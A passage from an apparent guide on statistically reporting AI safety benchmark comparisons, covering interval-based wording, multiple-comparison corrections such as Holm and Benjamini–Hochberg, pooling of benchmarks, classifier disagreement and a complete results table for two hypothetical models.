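Cautious wording is better than a false claim, but "may not" leaves readers to guess whether the effect was small or the study was. *Dealing with insufficient research evidence* makes a related point about the label "statistically non-significant", which depends on an arbitrary cut-off and covers both conclusive and inconclusive results. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by giving the change, the interval and what they mean for the decision. For the three results at the start of this section, the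 sentences could be:

- **Too small to matter:** "On 1,200 harmful prompts, model B's refusal rate was 0.3 percentage points lower than model A's (90% interval: −1.7 to +1.0). This is within the 5-point margin we set before the test, so the two models are equivalent on prompts of this kind."
- **Too imprecise to tell:** "On 40 harmful prompts, model B's refusal rate was 2.5 percentage points lower than model A's (95% interval: −15.4 to +10.4). The test was too small to show whether B refuses harmful requests less often, more often or about as often as A."
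- **Probable change that missed the threshold:** "Model B refused 94 of 120 harmful prompts and model A refused 102, a change of −6.7 percentage points (95% interval: −13.9 to +0.5; exact McNemar p = 0.115). B probably refuses less often, and the loss could be as large as 14 points, but we need more prompts to confirm it. We have not shown that B is as safe as A."

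## Reporting benchmarks that disagree

Most safety evaluations use several benchmarks, and their results rarely agree. Suppose the developer also compares models A and B on two hate benchmarks with 200 different prompts each. A single classifier scores all the responses from 0 to 1, where higher is more hateful.

| | Average difference, B − A | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate benchmark 1 | +0.060 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
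| Hate benchmark 2 | +0.030 | 0.025 | 0.23 |

The developer might report that the change made model B more hateful on the first benchmark but not on the second. The developer would then be claiming that the change had different effects on the two benchmarks, but neither p-value comes from a test of that difference.

### Significant on one benchmark but not the other

To test the claim, the developer subtracts one result from the other, which gives 0.060 − 0.030 = 0.030. Because the benchmarks have no prompts in common, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.025² + 0.025²) = 0.035. The difference is 0.85 standard errors from zero, so p = 0.40. Its 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.10, so the developer can't tell from these data whether the benchmarks differ.

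Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). It can occur even when the p-values are not close to 0.05. In a later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman considers two identical experiments with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second, yet the difference between the two estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error.

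The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found the mistake in about half of the articles with a factorial design (one that crosses two factors, such as treatment and sex). It was just as common in neuroscience a decade later.

Readers can make the same mistake with a table of results. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) compares average safety scores across types of harmful request. The score for child and animal abuse differs from the score for hate speech by 0.161, which is marked as not significant (adjusted p = 0.052), and from the score for malicious use by 0.168, which is marked as significant (adjusted p = 0.035). The scores for hate speech and malicious use are only 0.007 apart (adjusted p = 1.0), but a reader could conclude from the significance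 labels that models handle the two differently.

### Counting significant results

A summary such as "B was significantly worse on one of three benchmarks" can also mislead when the benchmarks differ in size, because the same change in rate can be significant on a large benchmark but not on a small one. If the benchmark in the refusal example were four times as large, the same pattern of changes would give 56 losses and 24 gains. The refusal rate would still fall by 6.7 points, but the p-value would drop from 0.115 to below 0.001.

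Benchmarks of different sizes often appear to disagree even when the true change is identical. Suppose model B's true refusal rate is 5 points lower on two benchmarks, one with 120 prompts and one with 521, and one pair in six is discordant on each. The smaller benchmark has 25% power and the larger has 80%. The probability that exactly one result is significant is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%, so the benchmarks will probably appear to disagree.

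The count also leaves out the direction of each effect. Three non-significant losses of safety are more concerning than one loss and two gains, also non-significant, but both would count as zero significant results out of three. Readers need the estimate and interval for every benchmark.

### Correcting for several tests

Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If the change had no effect and the developer ran three independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. The probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

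#### Holm's method

The simplest way to limit this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. A method published by the statistician Sture Holm in 1979 gives the same guarantee with less loss of power. For the refusal result and the two hate results, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest: 0.016, 0.115 and 0.23.
2. Multiply the smallest by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. This gives 0.049, 0.23 and 0.23. (The first p-value is 0.0164 before rounding.)
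3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match. A result can then never overtake one with a smaller original p-value.
4. Compare the adjusted values with 0.05.

After Holm's correction, only the first hate benchmark remains significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.049. That value is based on the normal distribution. A t-test on 200 prompts would give an unadjusted p-value of 0.017, which Holm's method would raise to 0.052. The two adjusted values are too close to count as different findings.

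#### False discovery control

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significant results that are false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides it by its rank, counting from the smallest. Then, moving from the largest p-value to the smallest, it lowers any adjusted value that is greater than the one ranked just after it to match that value. In the example, the adjusted values are 0.049, 0.17 and 0.23, so the conclusion is the same.

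Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method can give different results when there are many tests. Suppose a developer tests 20 categories of harm and the five smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010, with all the others above 0.05. Holm's method finds one significant result and Benjamini–Hochberg finds five. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful if the developer plans to investigate each significant category further and can tolerate an occasional false positive. Holm's method is safer if the developer will publicly claim every significant result. It is also valid however the tests are related, whereas the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires them to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

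#### Whether refusal, toxicity and hate form one family

Both methods require the evaluator to decide which tests belong to the same family. An evaluator could treat refusal, toxicity and hate as one family because all three inform the decision whether to release model B. If the developer would announce that B is less safe after a significant result on any of them, each additional test increases the chance of a false announcement.

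The argument against treating the benchmarks as a single family is that they measure different things. A rise in hateful text is no less real because the developer also counted refusals. A single family also allows a developer to hide a problem by adding tests. For example, adding the 12-prompt toxicity result to the other three would raise the adjusted p-value for the first hate benchmark from 0.049 to 0.066, which would weaken the evidence against Model B even though it also looked worse on the added test.

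The claim the developer wants to make is the best guide to which tests need a correction for multiple comparisons. "B is less safe on at least one measure" needs a correction across all the measures, because any one false alarm would make it seem true. "B produces more hateful text" needs a correction only across the hate tests. "B is no worse than A on refusal, toxicity or hate" needs no correction if B has to pass a non-inferiority test on all three. If that claim is false, B truly fails on at least one measure, and the test on that measure would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. Requiring B to pass every test lowers power, though, since three independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only 51% of the time.

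Medical researchers do not apply this distinction consistently. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* reviewed 28 trials with more than one primary outcome. Eight required success on every outcome, and 20 required success on only one. False claims are more likely when one success is enough, but 13 of those 20 trials made no adjustment for multiplicity.

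#### Searching for harm

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but also makes real effects harder to detect. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has 66% power after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, and 50% after a correction for ten. Power falls proportionally more on small benchmarks. With 20 discordant pairs, correcting for three tests raises the minimum number that must go in the same direction from 15 to 16, and the power to detect a 5-point drop in refusals falls from 25% to 12%.

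For a developer checking whether a change caused harm, missing a problem is usually worse than investigating unnecessarily. Drug regulators take a similar view of side effects. The US FDA's guidance on trial statistics accepts that adjusting for multiple tests is appropriate when researchers test safety hypotheses, but says missed effects are usually the greater concern. It also suggests using p-values to flag differences that deserve a closer look. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017), a set of slides on a European guideline, calls adjustment counterproductive for tests used as flags.

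A sensible compromise is to report both the original and the corrected p-values for the main outcomes. The developer can use the original p-value to decide whether to investigate a worrying result, preferably with new prompts, and the corrected one when announcing a finding.

#### Corrections applied to published rankings

In *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, Chandrahas (2026) re-analyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs, and Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to all of them, not just to the eight pairs of models ranked next to each other.

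Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, because under the correction an adjusted value cannot be lower than the one before it. Their unadjusted p-values, calculated from the published scores, are roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have been significant without the correction.

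Those models may still differ in accuracy. Chandrahas had only overall scores, so had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. If their answers had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test would have 29% smaller standard errors, and all three gaps would be significant even after correction. Chandrahas therefore describes three as an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps.

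In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes had six small models' individual answers to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Five of the 15 pairs of models were significantly different before correction for multiple comparisons, and three remained so after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

One of those three was no longer significant in a statistical model that also accounted for the subject of each question. Its p-value there was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally accurate models, which form six pairs. Without correction, at least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of simulations. Six independent tests would have given about 26%, but these tests were related because each model appeared in three of them.

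### Combining results

If two benchmarks measure the same thing on the same scale, the evaluator can combine them instead of choosing between them. The two hate benchmarks are good candidates because one classifier scored both and a higher score has the same meaning on each. The usual method gives more weight to more precise results:

pooled difference = Σ(d / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

standard error = 1 / √Σ(1 / SE²)

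Here d is the average difference on one benchmark and SE is its standard error. The two hate benchmarks have equal standard errors, so the pooled difference is the average of their differences, +0.045. Its standard error is 0.018 and its 95% interval is 0.010 to 0.080 (p = 0.011). Together, the benchmarks provide stronger evidence of an increase than either does alone, even though one was not significant.

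Pooling also reduces the number of tests. If the developer had planned to test only refusal and pooled hate, Holm's method would give adjusted p-values of 0.115 and 0.022. The FDA's guidance notes that avoiding multiple tests in this way can be better than correcting for them. But the developer has to decide to pool before seeing the results.

#### Multilevel models

The pooled standard error describes uncertainty about the average change on prompts like those in these two benchmarks. A developer who wants to make a claim about hateful output in general also has to allow for the effect varying from one benchmark to another. A multilevel model does this by giving each benchmark its own effect:

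difference on a prompt = μ + b + e

Here μ (mu) is the average change across all benchmarks of this kind, b is how far one benchmark's change is from that average, and e is the remaining variation between prompts. The model estimates τ (tau), the standard deviation of b. If τ is zero, the model gives the same result as simple pooling. If τ were 0.03, the standard error of the combined hate estimate would rise from 0.018 to 0.028, and its p-value from 0.011 to 0.10.

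The model also moves each benchmark's estimate towards the average, because an unusually high or low result is partly due to chance. With τ at 0.03, the two hate estimates would change from 0.060 and 0.030 to about 0.054 and 0.036. Two benchmarks provide almost no information about τ, so the developer would need many more to estimate it, but could show how the conclusion changes with different values of τ.

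An evaluator who models the original scores instead of the differences has to include a term for each prompt, or the analysis loses the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes at first included only a term for the subject of each question. The standard error for a comparison between two models was 0.0157, about the same as without pairing, and adding a term for each question reduced it to 0.0130. This version still assumes that the gap between two models is the same in every subject. An evaluator studying disagreement between benchmarks needs a statistical model that lets that gap vary.

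*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) fitted such a model to 12,150 individual responses from 45 language models as a check on its main analysis. It grouped the language models by family because those in the same family are likely to behave alike.

#### Counting benchmarks with an effect

Sometimes the evaluator can't pool the results but still wants to know on how many benchmarks the new model is worse. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, propose a valid alternative to counting significant results. It finds the largest number u for which the data support the claim that there is an effect on at least u of N benchmarks. To test each claim, the evaluator sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and asks whether the rest still contain evidence of an effect. There are two ways to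 do this:

- **Bonferroni version:** Multiply the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining. This works even if the benchmarks are related.
- **Fisher version:** Add up the natural logarithms of the remaining p-values, multiply by −2, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution that has twice as many degrees of freedom as there are remaining p-values. This is often more powerful, but the benchmarks must be independent.

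If the developer had planned one-sided tests for a loss of safety, the p-values would be 0.008 for the first hate benchmark, 0.058 for refusal and 0.115 for the second hate benchmark. The two versions then give these p-values:

| Claim | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|
| B is less safe on at least one of the three | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| B is less safe on at least two | 0.115 | 0.040 |
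| B is less safe on all three | 0.115 | 0.115 |

Only one result is significant, but the Fisher version supports a loss of safety on at least two benchmarks, because two moderately small p-values are unlikely to occur together by chance. The method does not show which two. Naming specific benchmarks requires Holm's method, which identifies only the first hate benchmark.

Dror and colleagues found similar gaps in published results. When they compared two programs that analyse sentence structure on seven kinds of text, only two differences were significant. But all seven p-values were below 0.17, and by the Fisher version's estimate, one program was better on at least five. Where datasets overlapped, the simple count of significant results was too high. One method for classifying product reviews was significantly better in 10 of 12 tests, but the valid estimate was 6. In a simulation with partly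 related datasets and no real effects, the Fisher version gave at least one false positive 23% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version.

The p-values must all test for a change in the same direction. Dror and colleagues list six languages in which they say one program labels parts of speech better than another, but by their own accuracy figures the other program did better in three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The same mistake in a safety evaluation would count improvements as evidence of harm.

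#### Results that should not be averaged

Refusal, toxicity and hate results do not belong in one average. A fall of 6.7 percentage points and a rise of 0.060 on a classifier's scale have no common unit. Converting both to rank-biserial correlations would remove the units, but these correlations do not measure how serious a change is.

Even measures with the same scale can cancel each other out. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) studied a safety leaderboard that averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two use moderation classifiers to check for harmful language in its output. They generated a new set of harmful requests, ranked models on it, and compared that ranking with the leaderboard's. Kendall's tau was −0.016 for the nine-test average, so the leaderboard did not predict the new ranking. Tau was 0.670 for the seven refusal tests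 alone.

Their check on another leaderboard, HELM Safety, is less convincing. Scores on XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, correlated negatively with the new ranking (−0.511), as one would expect if HELM's average also mixes conflicting measures. But across the ten models that both rankings covered, that average agreed with the new ranking slightly better (0.600) than HELM's refusal tests did alone (0.511). Mixing different measures therefore does not always ruin a ranking, but it can, and reporting the results separately avoids that risk.

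### Real reasons for disagreement

Once chance and sample size are ruled out as explanations, benchmarks may still disagree because they measure different harms, use different scorers or have no room for scores to move. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* contains examples of all three. Gugg and colleagues ran five models on four safety benchmarks, first in the normal way and then with an instruction to summarize each prompt instead of responding to it. The change had very different effects on Mistral 7B's results:

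| Benchmark and measure | Normal task | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful behavior | 89.0% | 13.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer: refusals | 74.9% | 41.0% |
| ToxiGen, hateful prompts: toxic text | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts: toxic text | 5.9% | 24.4% |

When it summarizes, the model seems much safer on HarmBench but much less safe on the other three benchmarks. These results are compatible. A summary of a request for bomb instructions contains no instructions, so HarmBench's classifier is unlikely to flag it. But the summary isn't a refusal either, and a summary of a hateful statement may well repeat the hate. Averaging the four benchmarks would hide the most useful finding, that summarizing reduced one kind of harm and increased another.

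#### The same responses with four classifiers

Gugg and colleagues also ran all four benchmarks' classifiers on every response. Agreement between two classifiers was below 0.20 in 22 of 24 comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other two were 0.384, between the classifiers from HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, and 0.331, between the two toxicity classifiers. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* suggests that shared training data or similar designs explain these two. Another likely reason is that the first pair checks whether a model complied with a harmful request, while the second pair checks for toxic language.

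Low agreement does not prove that any of the classifiers is wrong. A polite set of instructions for making a weapon is harmful but not toxic, so a harm classifier and a toxicity classifier should disagree about it. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement used here, is also low when one classifier flags far more responses than the other. If one flags 200 of 1,000 responses and the other flags 20 of those 200 and no others, they agree on 82% of responses, but kappa is 0.15.

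A developer whose benchmarks disagree can run the same check. If the benchmarks have different scorers, the developer can apply both scorers to both sets of responses to see whether the disagreement comes from the scorers or the prompts. Rescoring takes far fewer resources than generating new responses.

#### Floors and ceilings

Saturated benchmarks can also seem to disagree with harder ones. In the normal task, the five models produced toxic text for 0% to 1.5% of ToxiGen's hateful prompts, while their rates of harmful behavior on HarmBench ranged from 3.5% to 89%. A change that made all five models safer could have a large effect on HarmBench and almost none on ToxiGen. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) similarly attributes an apparent conflict between its measures of unsafe content and refusal to floor and ceiling effects rather than opposite trends in safety.

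Small differences between scores near the bottom of a scale may have nothing to do with harm. In *TriEval* (2026), a judge model gave four models average toxicity scores between 0.050 and 0.085, even though all four had refused every harmful prompt. The differences came from the wording of the refusals. Models that discussed the request before declining scored slightly higher than those that refused at once. If this benchmark disagreed with a refusal benchmark, a developer could ignore the difference in toxicity.

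### The complete report

A report should list every benchmark the developer ran, including any that found no significant difference or that the developer abandoned. Otherwise readers can't tell how selectively the developer reported results. Suppose a change lowers the refusal rate by 5 points on four independent benchmarks, each with 25% power to detect the drop. The chance that at least one result is significant is 68%, and a developer who left out the significant results could make the change look harmless.

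The report should also separate main outcomes, which the developer chose before the test to base a decision on, from exploratory ones, which can only suggest what to test next. In its guidance, the FDA recommends a similar separation for drug trials and asks researchers to state in their plan how they will correct for multiple tests or why they think no correction is needed. In the example, refusal and the two hate benchmarks are the main outcomes. Toxicity is exploratory because 12 prompts are too few to support a decision.

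| | Refusal | Hate 1 | Hate 2 | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Main | Main | Main | Exploratory |
| Prompts | 120 | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| Score | Yes or no | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Safer direction | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Increases, decreases, zeros | 6, 14, 100 | 30, 14, 156 | 25, 17, 158 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Change, B − A | −6.7 points | +0.060 | +0.030 | +0.04 |
| 95% interval | −13.9 to +0.5 | +0.011 to +0.109 | −0.019 to +0.079 | −0.005 to +0.135 |
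| Rank-biserial correlation | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.19 | +0.64 |
| Test | Exact McNemar | Normal test of the average | Normal test of the average | Exact Wilcoxon |
| p | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.23 | 0.084 |
| Holm-adjusted p | 0.23 | 0.049 | 0.23 | Not adjusted |
| Minimum detectable effect | 10 points | 0.07 | 0.07 | r of about 0.85 |

The change in toxicity is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, and the other changes are averages. For the hate benchmarks, the developer decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as zero. Notes to the table should give the version of each scorer, the models' settings, the number of responses per prompt and any margin fixed before the test.

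The written summary could then be:

"We compared models A and B on four benchmarks and report all of them. Model A refused 102 of 120 harmful prompts and model B refused 94, a change of −6.7 percentage points (95% interval: −13.9 to +0.5; adjusted p = 0.23). B's average hate score was 0.060 higher than A's on the first hate benchmark (0.011 to 0.109; adjusted p = 0.049) and 0.030 higher on the second (−0.019 to 0.079; adjusted p = 0.23). These two increases do not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and the planned pooled estimate is 0.045 (0.010 to 0.080). In an exploratory test of 12 prompts, B was more toxic than A on seven and less toxic on three (unadjusted p = 0.084). All four differences are in the direction of lower safety, and the evidence is strongest for hate. We have not shown that B is as safe as A on any of these measures, and we did not test whether it refuses more harmless requests."

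The developer should publish the score for each prompt along with the summary so that other researchers can run paired tests. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, the developer should share the scores privately.
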